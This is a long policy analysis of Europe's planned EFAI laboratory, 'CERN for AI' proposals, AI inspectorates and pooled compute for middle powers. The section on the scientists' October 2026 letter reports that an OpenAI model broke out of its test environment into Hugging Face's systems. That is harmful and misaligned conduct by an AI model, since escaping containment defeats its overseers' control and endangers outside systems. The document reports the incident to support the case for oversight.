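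The states' promise is weaker. The Élysée says they are "planning" to give access to public machines, while Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium*, a Polish news report, describes them as still analysing the possibility. The planned 100 million GPU hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. What the laboratory could train with them depends on the type of chip and how many it can use at once.

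It is also unclear how the founders arrived at €1 billion. If the €200 million or so beyond the private pledge represents the states' 500 million GPU hours, the founders valued each hour at about €0.40, well below the usual commercial rate for a modern AI chip. They may have counted only running costs, or left out most of the public compute. The total is therefore a poor guide to what the laboratory will be able to spend.

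EFAI would open in 2027 with little more than €1 billion in resources, most of it spread over five years. That is small next to the €30 billion to €35 billion over three years that the Centre for Future Generations wanted for its European laboratory. The think tank's *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on an earlier version of EFAI, cited an Epoch AI estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could afford frontier training from 2027.

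### From "frontier" to "future"

France and Germany first presented the plan, then called the European Frontier AI Initiative, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The summit also produced promises of €12 billion in private investment, according to the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank. Despite the similar names, the initiative is separate from the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge and SPRIND's Next Frontier AI programme. The announcement, as quoted by the Centre for Future Generations, promised the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world". The initiative would develop more capable and reliable models, and hand promising work to companies once private capital could take over. It was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026.

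In January, Bertuzzi reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026) that 30 leading researchers backed the plan, according to an internal document, and that the launch was due in late March. By February, the early priorities included AI agents, reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and AI for the physical world, according to Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026). The organisers had not yet settled the funding, location or leadership.

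Italy asked to become a founding partner and wanted more European countries to join. La Nación's *Tecno* reports that the Italian research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, wrote to the French and German ministers to offer support. The physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi had been campaigning for a European centre and argued that it should be public and do open research, so that no company gained a monopoly on the technology.

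The initiative did not launch in March as planned. In July, *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still described the Commission's plan as a "coordination mechanism" and a platform for investment. By December the plan had seven founding states, corporate partners and a legal structure, and "Future" had replaced "Frontier" in its name.

The founders now emphasise research beyond large language models, the text-based systems behind today's chatbots. They want to study world models, which predict how a physical scene will change after an action, along with new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. This is a sensible choice with this budget, because a laboratory looking for neglected methods can do useful work without matching the largest training runs.

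But it makes the promise of independence harder to keep. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory as part of an effort to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. A hospital that uses an American model today will still depend on it until someone turns the laboratory's research into an equally good product.

### Whether private investors leave a gap

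Private investors have already put a lot of money into world models, one of EFAI's main subjects. AMI Labs, a Paris company founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in a single funding round in early 2026 to develop them, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026). That is more than EFAI's private partners have promised over five years.

The founders could fairly reply that investors were backing one of the most famous scientists in the field. A non-profit laboratory could support less famous people and publish their findings. Investors in AMI Labs, who include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment company, will presumably want a return. On this evidence, openness is a stronger argument for EFAI than a shortage of capital.

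The founders have not decided how open the laboratory will be. Libnanews points out that they have set no licences for results, models or model weights. They want open science, but they also want the laboratory to produce start-ups, and investors usually prefer start-ups with exclusive rights to their technology. The Centre for Future Generations had wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive research in-house, with strong protection against theft. That would also limit what it could publish.

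Public funding for independent research generally falls outside EU state aid rules if the organisation spreads its results widely. Companies with a decisive influence over such an organisation must not receive preferential access to its results. If AMD or Schwarz Digits had that much influence, giving it first claim on the model weights could put the laboratory's public funding at legal risk.

### An American chipmaker as a founding partner

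On the announced terms, the EDIC is the shareholder, so the companies would not get the votes they have in a consortium and could not use them to block an embarrassing safety finding. The partners chosen so far also have less reason to block one, because neither AMD nor Schwarz Digits is a leading developer of frontier models. For the same reason, they cannot offer much of the unpublished knowledge about large training runs that supporters of consortia hope to get from company owners.

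Both companies have other interests in the project. AMD is supplying the chips for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer due in Finland in the second half of 2027 under a €387.8 million contract (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*). In April AMD (2026) announced an agreement with the French government to give researchers more access to its computing resources. Finland and France are founders of EFAI, and their public machines could supply some of its GPU hours. AMD benefits if European researchers write software for its chips instead of Nvidia's, and if their governments then buy more AMD chips. It has also bet $8.2 billion on virtual worlds, a related field, according to Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026).

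Schwarz Digits is competing to build one of the EU's AI gigafactories, according to WNOZ's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories*. If it wins, some of the computer time it gives EFAI could come from a data centre that taxpayers helped pay for.

None of this is improper, but companies can have influence without holding shares. When private partners provide up to four fifths of the announced resources, managers will hesitate to start a project that might drive a partner away. The founders could reduce the problem by publishing each firm's contribution and making it binding for the full five years, whatever the laboratory studies.

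AMD's role also leaves Europe dependent on American technology, since the US government can restrict exports of AMD's chips. Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, made a similar complaint about the Berlin summit where France and Germany presented the original plan, arguing that the summit's declaration suited people who wanted to avoid a serious confrontation with the United States. That criticism predates the launch by a year and concerns the summit as a whole, but the choice of AMD fits it well.

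The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the Paris conference that Europe must focus its investments "where the risks of dependency are the greatest", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). On chips, Europe has little choice for now, because no European company sells a comparable alternative on the scale it needs. IBTimes UK's *EU Opens Bids for Seven AI Super-Hubs* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. The lack of a European alternative is a good reason to buy American chips, but a weaker reason to make an American supplier a founding partner. A laboratory can change suppliers when it buys its next machine, but it would find it much harder to part with a founder that also helped pay for its research.

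### Leaders, new members and elections

An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for dividing public compute. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network, Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich and Piotr Sankowski, who directs Poland's IDEAS research institute. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee do not formally represent their employers or governments. They only advise, and the founders have not said who will make the final appointment.

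All seven founding states are in the EU, although the 2025 plan invited international partners. The Centre for Future Generations wanted Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to take part, as in its own blueprint. The law allows countries outside the EU to join, and Ukraine is already a member of an EDIC for public administration, with Norway and Moldova as observers. Disputes over the EU's research programmes might therefore be less likely to affect British or Swiss membership of EFAI than membership of a Joint Undertaking. But countries outside the EU could never hold a majority of the votes, and they might need separate permission to use computers that the EU had helped to buy.

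Having seven governments also gives EFAI some protection from what happened to the US AI Safety Institute when one administration changed its purpose. If one state loses interest, the other six can continue. But each state has to approve its contribution under its own procedures, and France and Finland have national elections due in spring 2027, around the time the laboratory is supposed to open. Macron, who co-chaired the launch summit, cannot stand for a third consecutive term, and no treaty will prevent the next French president from using the computer time for something else.

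## The case against building a joint laboratory

Some critics would oppose a joint laboratory whoever owned it. They argue that governments should put their money and diplomatic effort into inspecting existing AI laboratories, because there are already plenty of them and very few inspectors. They usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons.

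These critics object to each version of a "CERN for AI" for a different reason. Their targets fall into three groups.

The most ambitious version of a joint laboratory would pause the race between companies and merge their frontier work into one project. Many critics agree that this would make AI safer, and some would support it if it were a real option. They don't expect it to become one, because the heads of rival companies would have to give up control of their firms. Even Mistral, a French developer well behind the leaders, would probably refuse. Setting up a new agency would be much easier.

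A new laboratory that trains its own models has far more political support, especially in Europe, where advocates present it as a route to sovereignty or trustworthy AI. The objection is that unless the leading companies stop, the new laboratory will stay two or three generations behind them. It would then have little influence on how anyone builds the most capable models, and it might add to the competition.

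The last version of the joint laboratory is an international centre for safety research. Critics say it would lack power, because if it found a dangerous flaw in a model, it could publish a paper but could not stop the company from releasing the model.

The objection to a catch-up laboratory is persuasive if the aim is safety, but it matters less to EFAI's founders, who mainly want European research and companies. The objection to a safety centre is weaker, because governments need research before they can write enforceable rules. For example, they cannot enforce a ban on models that can copy themselves to other computers without a reliable test for that ability.

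The argument against a joint laboratory assumes that political will and enforcement are scarcer than research. It appeals most to people who expect a catastrophe within a few years, since a laboratory that takes three years to build would be of little use to them.

Governments may not have to choose between a joint laboratory and an oversight body. People who work on catastrophic risk now talk mostly about an IAEA for AI, while the laboratory has more money and support than ever in European industrial policy. France is pursuing both. According to a post in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, a discussion thread on AI safety, France raised the loss of control over AI at the UN Security Council and called for nuclear-style governance of frontier models. It has pressed for this oversight while working on EFAI, which is some evidence against the claim that a laboratory is a distraction.

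### Red lines and inspectors

Supporters of inspection want governments to agree first on "red lines", things no AI system may do or be used for. More than 200 scientists and politicians signed a call for such an agreement in September 2025. Their examples included AI that launches nuclear weapons or replicates itself without human help (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). They wanted the red lines in place by the end of 2026, but governments look very likely to miss that deadline.

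An inspection body would come later to verify that states and companies were keeping to the agreement. Advocates of this order point to the ozone treaties, in which governments accepted a general convention in 1985 and added specific limits from 1987. They also cite nuclear controls, but the IAEA began work in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. That history suggests an agency can start with modest powers and get stronger ones later.

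Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an international body to set protocols for new models, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella endorsed it, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. But endorsing a body that does not exist does not commit a company to anything. Accepting inspectors who could delay a release would be stronger evidence of support.

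Belfield, whose allied partnership would build frontier models, also has one of the more specific plans for an inspectorate. An International AI Agency would monitor and harmonise national rules, which could require risk assessments, advance approval, reports on data centre use and a check before release. The agency would enforce its decisions by restricting chip imports, according to *IAEA and CERN for AI*, a project summary from the Future of Life Institute, which funded Belfield's work with a $15,000 grant. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import enough chips to build up large amounts of compute.

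Cutting off access to leading AI chips would be a stronger sanction than most treaties have, since so few firms supply them. But it would require Washington to give up some control of its export policy. Chips are also hard to track, as the smuggling into China shows.

At least one leading advocate of inspection, Belfield, thinks the agency and a joint laboratory would reinforce each other, and so does not think inspection makes the laboratory unnecessary.

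### What inspectors could verify

Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an IAEA for AI would need to know where the largest data centres are and be able to inspect them for missing chips. Counting chips is feasible because they are physical objects from few suppliers, but finding out what they are used for is much harder. Inspectors can measure the composition of enriched uranium, whereas the same chips can run a chatbot in the morning and train a model for cyberattacks in the afternoon. Anyone who has the finished weights can also copy them to another country. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, warned that nuclear technology and AI are very different.

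Inspectors also lack good methods for checking what companies tell them. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that there is no credible way to verify claims about a model's capabilities, training or safety measures. Brundage and colleagues (2026) conclude that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Someone would have to develop those methods, and a joint laboratory is one place where that could happen.

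Even good inspectors depend on governments to act. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, examines the mixed record of the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the OPCW, in Iran, Syria and Russia. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons in 2014, yet international investigators held its government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, but less than six months later a Russian-developed nerve agent poisoned a former spy in England. IAEA inspectors reported on Iran's uranium enrichment for years, but Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

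Brundage takes Iran as proof that inspection alone would not prevent international crises over AI. The example also weakens the critics' objection that a safety research centre could not make anyone act on the findings it published, because an inspectorate often couldn't either.

### What a laboratory would be worth

Other doubts concern value for money. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), by the American policy research organisation RAND, approaches this as a question of business strategy. It reviews CERN's history and draws five concepts of a CERN for AI from other scholars' proposals. Because people disagree about the laboratory's form, function and purpose, RAND recommends a single method for comparing the value of each concept and the obstacles to it.

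The method is the "five forces" model, which the Harvard economist Michael Porter published in 1979 to explain why some industries earn more than others. A firm keeps less of the value it creates if it has strong rivals, if newcomers can easily enter the market, if customers can use a substitute, or if its suppliers or buyers can dictate terms. For a public laboratory, the equivalent of profit would be the benefit its members get for their money.

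The table applies Porter's questions to three of the jobs a joint body could do. The answers follow from who now holds the compute, researchers and models, and are not RAND's own.

| Force | Training frontier models | Safety research | Computer time for universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Companies with far more compute | Company teams and national institutes, which may share findings | National computing programmes, most of them oversubscribed |
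| New entrants | Well-funded start-ups and Chinese developers | Small groups can start cheaply but may lack model access | Few, because there is little profit in it |
| Substitutes | Buying access to a model or downloading an open one | Audits and companies' own research | Renting from a cloud company |
| Suppliers | Chipmakers, cloud companies and scarce engineers | Developers, who can refuse access | Chipmakers, though older chips will often do |
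| Buyers | Users who can switch to a better model | Regulators and companies, who can ignore the results | Researchers with few alternatives |

A joint laboratory for frontier models does badly on every criterion. A laboratory that provides computing to universities does much better, because its users have few alternatives and don't always need the newest chips. A safety research laboratory would have friendlier rivals, but its most important suppliers would be the companies it studies.

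In Porter's model, powerful suppliers usually charge high prices. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in its 2025 financial year, so about $3 of every $4 customers paid was left after the cost of making the product. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (Reddel and Pataki, 2024) set out a European plan that needed about 200,000 Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100 at the time, the chips would have cost $6 billion, of which about $4.5 billion would have been Nvidia's gross profit. Naming the supplier in the plan also makes it harder for the buyer to bargain.

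Delivery may matter more than price. An order for 200,000 H100s would be very large for a research body, but it would equal only about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia would have little reason to serve the laboratory before Microsoft or Google, which will place larger orders the following year. The laboratory could strengthen its position with Nvidia by buying some of its chips from AMD, signing long contracts or ordering jointly with national supercomputing centres. But AMD, like Nvidia, depends on TSMC and is subject to American export rules. The American government could forbid either company's sales to the laboratory, and Porter's model does not treat government as a separate force.

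Porter's model is also a poor guide to benefits that a laboratory gives away. In 1993 CERN let anyone use its World Wide Web software for free. A firm that did this would have failed to capture the value of its most successful invention, but for a public laboratory it was a great success. Porter's questions are therefore better for judging whether a laboratory could survive and bargain than whether the world would gain from it.

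### The network of national institutes

Governments already cooperate on AI testing without a joint laboratory. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. No treaty binds the members to the network, and each pays for its own staff and tests.

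The members' first joint exercise tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. The institutes learned that small differences in test setup could change the score. This is useful to regulators because the same model might otherwise pass in one country and fail in another. A second exercise in 2025 tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. A third covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

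Joint exercises by the network of institutes cost very little compared with a new laboratory, and they have produced shared methods within months. But the first two used models whose weights anyone could download, so they provide little evidence about whether the network could examine an unreleased model. For that, each institute needs its own agreement with the developer, and the developer's government has to tolerate the arrangement. China is also not a founding member.

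*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends a treaty under which models trained with more than a set amount of compute would need audits, and the network of institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. These powers would make the network an inspectorate, and it would face the same problems of verification and consent.

Middle powers could apply some pressure without waiting for the United States and China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. Noema's earlier essay *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also suggested tying market access to global standards. This approach answers the complaint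 about enforcement better than most plans, because a government can block sales in its own territory without anyone else's permission. However, it would not cover a model that a company used only internally. LaForge and Orr also want governments to share testing facilities, so they too see a need for some joint technical capacity.

### The UN panel and a small institute

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly chose a cheaper kind of scientific body when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. Each year they review and report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without recommending particular policies. They do not cover military uses. The Assembly appointed the first members in February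 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The panel can give governments, including those with no AI institute, a shared account of the evidence. Like the climate panel, it does no experiments, and it cannot require companies to supply data.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes something smaller than a joint laboratory, with about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year. The scholars would work out basic concepts for governing AI, much as RAND's researchers developed ideas such as second-strike capability for nuclear strategy. They would not need access to companies' models or training data, so they would avoid the problems a laboratory would have with its suppliers. But without that access, they could not check whether a particular model was dangerous.

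### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern neural networks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containment (the barriers that stop a model from reaching systems it should not) and keep a register of serious failures. As a first step, developers would keep such models off outside networks until better barriers exist.

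The letter followed several escapes by AI models during testing. In the summer, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as BetaKit reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). A month before the letter, six leading companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures, but it had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists wanted developers to report every containment failure to the new body, which would eventually publish the reports.

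The signatories asked for oversight, not a joint laboratory, which fits their diagnosis. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, a report by the technology site Lowyat.NET, quotes the letter's description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who did not sign, also regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures, though he takes this as a reason to doubt that they reveal an existential risk. If the problem was a badly isolated test machine, companies already know how to fix it and need somebody to make them do so.

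Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the scientists' call for an international AI safety body, compared the proposed body to independent air accident investigators, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. Airlines learn from each other's crashes because investigators publish the causes. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, Walsh added that countries could share reports without adopting identical regulations, which should make the idea easier to accept.

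Air accident investigators have legal powers to secure wreckage and question witnesses, but the proposed body would have only the powers that governments later gave it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would go further by regulating testing and release as well as incident reports. He discussed it with other G7 ministers in September, but it is still only an idea.

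### Inspectors need a laboratory too

Defenders of joint research can accept most of this and still reply that inspectors who cannot run their own experiments must rely on what companies tell them. Chatham House argues that a CERN-like safety body would need its own computing power and privileged access to company models. An oversight body would need both for much the same reasons. To certify a containment system, the body's staff would have to test whether a capable model could break out of it.

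The example of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates supports the defenders' case. The IAEA analyses samples collected by its inspectors at its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and sends other samples to approved laboratories in member states. The OPCW opened a new research and testing centre near The Hague in 2023 for roughly €34 million. Both agencies have ways to check what a state tells them, and they don't make weapons in order to understand them.

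An AI inspectorate could copy this arrangement, with a small central laboratory and the national institutes as its approved partners. Testing needs far less compute than training a frontier model. A thousand rented chips running all year would supply about 8.8 million GPU hours, less than a tenth of what EFAI's member states plan to provide. At $2.50 per GPU hour, that would cost $22 million, and salaries might cost more.

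With those resources, the laboratory could repeat a company's safety tests, reproduce reported incidents, and find out how easily someone could retrain a model to ignore its safeguards. It could do some containment work without any company's permission, because an open-weight model is capable enough to expose many weak barriers. For the strongest closed models, its staff might have to work inside the developer's data centre so that the weights never left.

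A testing laboratory of this size would meet the need for independent expertise, but it would not replace every joint research project. Researchers studying how dangerous behaviour develops during training need to train models themselves, sometimes large ones, and a thousand chips would limit them to fairly small experiments. The laboratory also would not help a government that wants its own supply of frontier AI, or a university group that needs computer time to study proteins.

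## Could states outside the United States and China gather enough compute?

A government that wants its own supply of frontier AI needs far more than the thousand chips that would be enough for a testing laboratory. In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy specialists argued in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) that middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", could get enough compute by pooling what they have. They claim that a partnership of bridge powers could produce frontier models, and that these countries need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty, economies and security. The 29 include Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the scientists' call for international oversight, and Holger Hoos of CAIRNE, who wants a European laboratory modelled on CERN.

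They start from a dilemma. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI gives foreigners the power to cut off its service, copy its data or raise its prices. A country that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways out:

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Nearly, but several months behind, and sellers can restrict access | No, because sellers can refuse service | Cheap at first, with lasting dependence |
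| Adopt open models | No, more than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Partly | Cheap |
| Back national champions | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partly, since they may need foreign owners | Expensive for each country |
| Form a multinational partnership | Achievable | Yes, through joint control and guaranteed access | Yes, because members share the cost |

This table is adapted from Public AI's brief on an Airbus for AI, with the partnership added as a fourth strategy. The partnership comes out best in every column. The comparison is a little unfair to the other three strategies, because countries already use them and have seen their faults, but nobody has yet seen the partnership's.

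Open models may also be a better option than they appear in the table. Elsewhere in the memo, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that some open models are only about three months behind in certain capabilities, which would be good enough for most hospitals and tax offices. But they argue that licences can forbid important uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military ones, and that governments may stop developers from releasing weights once models become dangerous enough. The second argument is stronger, because a government can block new releases even though nobody can recall weights that a country has already downloaded.

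The best argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it rises with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the plan on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Ten countries could share the cost of one training run, and each could then run the model on its own machines for its own citizens.

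### What frontier training might cost

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading training run and the leading compute cluster up to 2028.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projection for training runs starts with the estimated $480 million cost of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiplies it by 2.4 for each later year, because the cost of the most compute-intensive models grew at about that rate from 2016 to 2024. The projection for clusters starts with the $3 billion of hardware used for Grok 3 and multiplies it by 1.9 a year.

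In their notes, they warn that the training figures leave out salaries and that each figure covers one run or one cluster, while a leading company may undertake several such projects a year. They also repeat Epoch AI's caution that the method "lacks reliability or has significant limitations". Other forecasts they cite are much higher, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

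So far, the infrastructure has grown roughly as projected. The memo cited expected spending of more than $300 billion by American companies in 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, put spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion for 2026. But some of the year's best models seem to have needed much smaller training runs than these projections suggest.

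### What 100 million GPU hours could train

EFAI offers a convenient test, since its member states plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year. If every chip were an Nvidia H100, the calculation would go as follows:

1. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU hours would keep about 11,400 chips running without pause.
2. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second in the number format most often used for training. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other. At 40% use, each would do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
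3. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so one GPU hour gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.
4. A hundred million GPU hours therefore give about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

The result depends on which chips are used. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer uses an older generation that is about a third as fast as the H100 for this work. The same number of hours on such chips would give about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips newer than the H100 would give more than the H100 does.

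Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some of those models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

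On paper, EFAI's public machines could supply enough operations in one year to train a model like most of the Claude models of 2026. Doing 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40% use, which would cost $175 million at $2.50 an hour. Abecassis and colleagues projected more than six times that for 2026, but they were estimating the most expensive training run in the world, while Kaplan was describing most of one company's models. Someone replying in the same discussion thread pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

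If a capable model needs so little compute, other groups can build one too. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because inspectors who watch only the largest clusters could miss a dangerous model. Since June, Anthropic has urged governments to regulate large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported.

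### Why one training run is not enough

Kaplan's figure measures the compute that went into finished models. A laboratory also needs compute for experiments, failed runs, and generating and checking training data. Anthropic now uses a lot of AI in its research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that the company studied more than 30,000 AI agents working at the same time on research and engineering. A joint laboratory that worked this way would need chips to run its agents even before it began training models.

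Serving users takes even more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the total was 4 million, the average company had over 100 times as many as EFAI's 11,400 chips. Much of that compute presumably runs models for paying customers, which a research laboratory could leave to others. But governments that want guaranteed access for their hospitals and ministries would have to provide the computing capacity for it.

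Training methods matter as much as the number of operations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A newcomer with the same compute but poorer methods would train a weaker model.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits on AI development partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss is better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, according to IT之家), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (149 against 137). This suggests that a laboratory can make up for less pretraining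 with better reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for middle powers. However, reinforcement learning also takes compute, and the companies keep their best methods for it secret.

### Whether the chips are in the right places

The compute for one large training run also has to be concentrated at one or a few sites. The chips work on a single calculation and must combine their results often, so slow connections leave expensive machines idle. This table shows how long 10²⁶ operations would take on different machines at 40% utilization, if they did nothing else. It counts each Nvidia GB200 chip at Abilene as 2.5 H100s.

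| Machines | H100 equivalents | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A small testing laboratory | 1,000 | About 8 years |
| EFAI's planned GPU hours | 11,400 | About 8 months |
| All of JUPITER, in Germany | 24,000 | About 4 months |
| A planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 or more | A month or less |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in December 2025 | About 250,000 | About 12 days |

An eight-month run could be out of date before it finished, and a team that found a mistake in the sixth month would have no time to start again. EFAI could finish sooner by using its hours over a shorter period, but the states would have to give it most of a large machine for several months and make other scientists wait.

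Abecassis and colleagues hope to join data centres across borders. They point to work by GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. This addresses governments' worries about sending sensitive data abroad, but it does not show that several countries can train a frontier model together as efficiently as one large site can. Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated compute will keep an advantage, which they call marginal. EU governments seem to think the advantage is larger. The text they prepared, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), lets a gigafactory spread over several sites only if one of them is big enough to be a gigafactory by itself.

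No site in Europe is close to that size yet. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They list Italy among the allies with no major known site, so Italy's Leonardo, a leading public supercomputer, apparently falls below their threshold.

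Countries other than the United States and China still have plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. These countries received 18% of recent supply. If they also held 18% of the worldwide total, they had nearly 3 million, or about 250 times what EFAI expects to use. But most of these chips belong to companies that already have customers for them. Governments lack a large number of chips that they can direct to one project.

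### The delayed gigafactories

The EU's gigafactories were supposed to fill much of this gap. Abecassis and colleagues assumed the EU would have five by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips.

That date now looks very unlikely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the programme with Stargate Abilene, which received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. That month, the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Construction of the gigafactories had not begun by June 2026, but the Commission has since opened bidding for seven sites. In most of the countries the Carnegie study examined, a data centre takes two to three years to go from approval to running chips. A gigafactory approved in 2027 on a new site would therefore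 probably open in 2029 or 2030.

By then, a gigafactory will no longer match the leading clusters. The Council of the EU puts the cost of a gigafactory at €3 billion to €5 billion, which would have paid for one of the world's leading clusters in 2025 or 2026. If the memo's projection is right, the leading cluster of 2028 would cost roughly four to six times as much.

A joint laboratory also could not simply take over the gigafactories. Consortia of companies and public partners will build them and run them more commercially than EuroHPC's existing supercomputers. The EU can contribute by buying computer time in advance, worth up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. If that equipment cost €4 billion, the EU could buy €680 million worth of time. At €2 per GPU hour, this would be 340 million hours, or more than three years of EFAI's planned public supply. But the Council of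 the EU intends this time mainly for start-ups and small companies. To give one laboratory a large share, governments would have to change those priorities or pay for additional time.

The delays have more to do with electricity than with money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt American data centre that opens a year late loses about $540 million of its value, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. That calculation is for a commercial owner, but delay would also hurt a public laboratory, because its chips would be closer to obsolete when they came into use.

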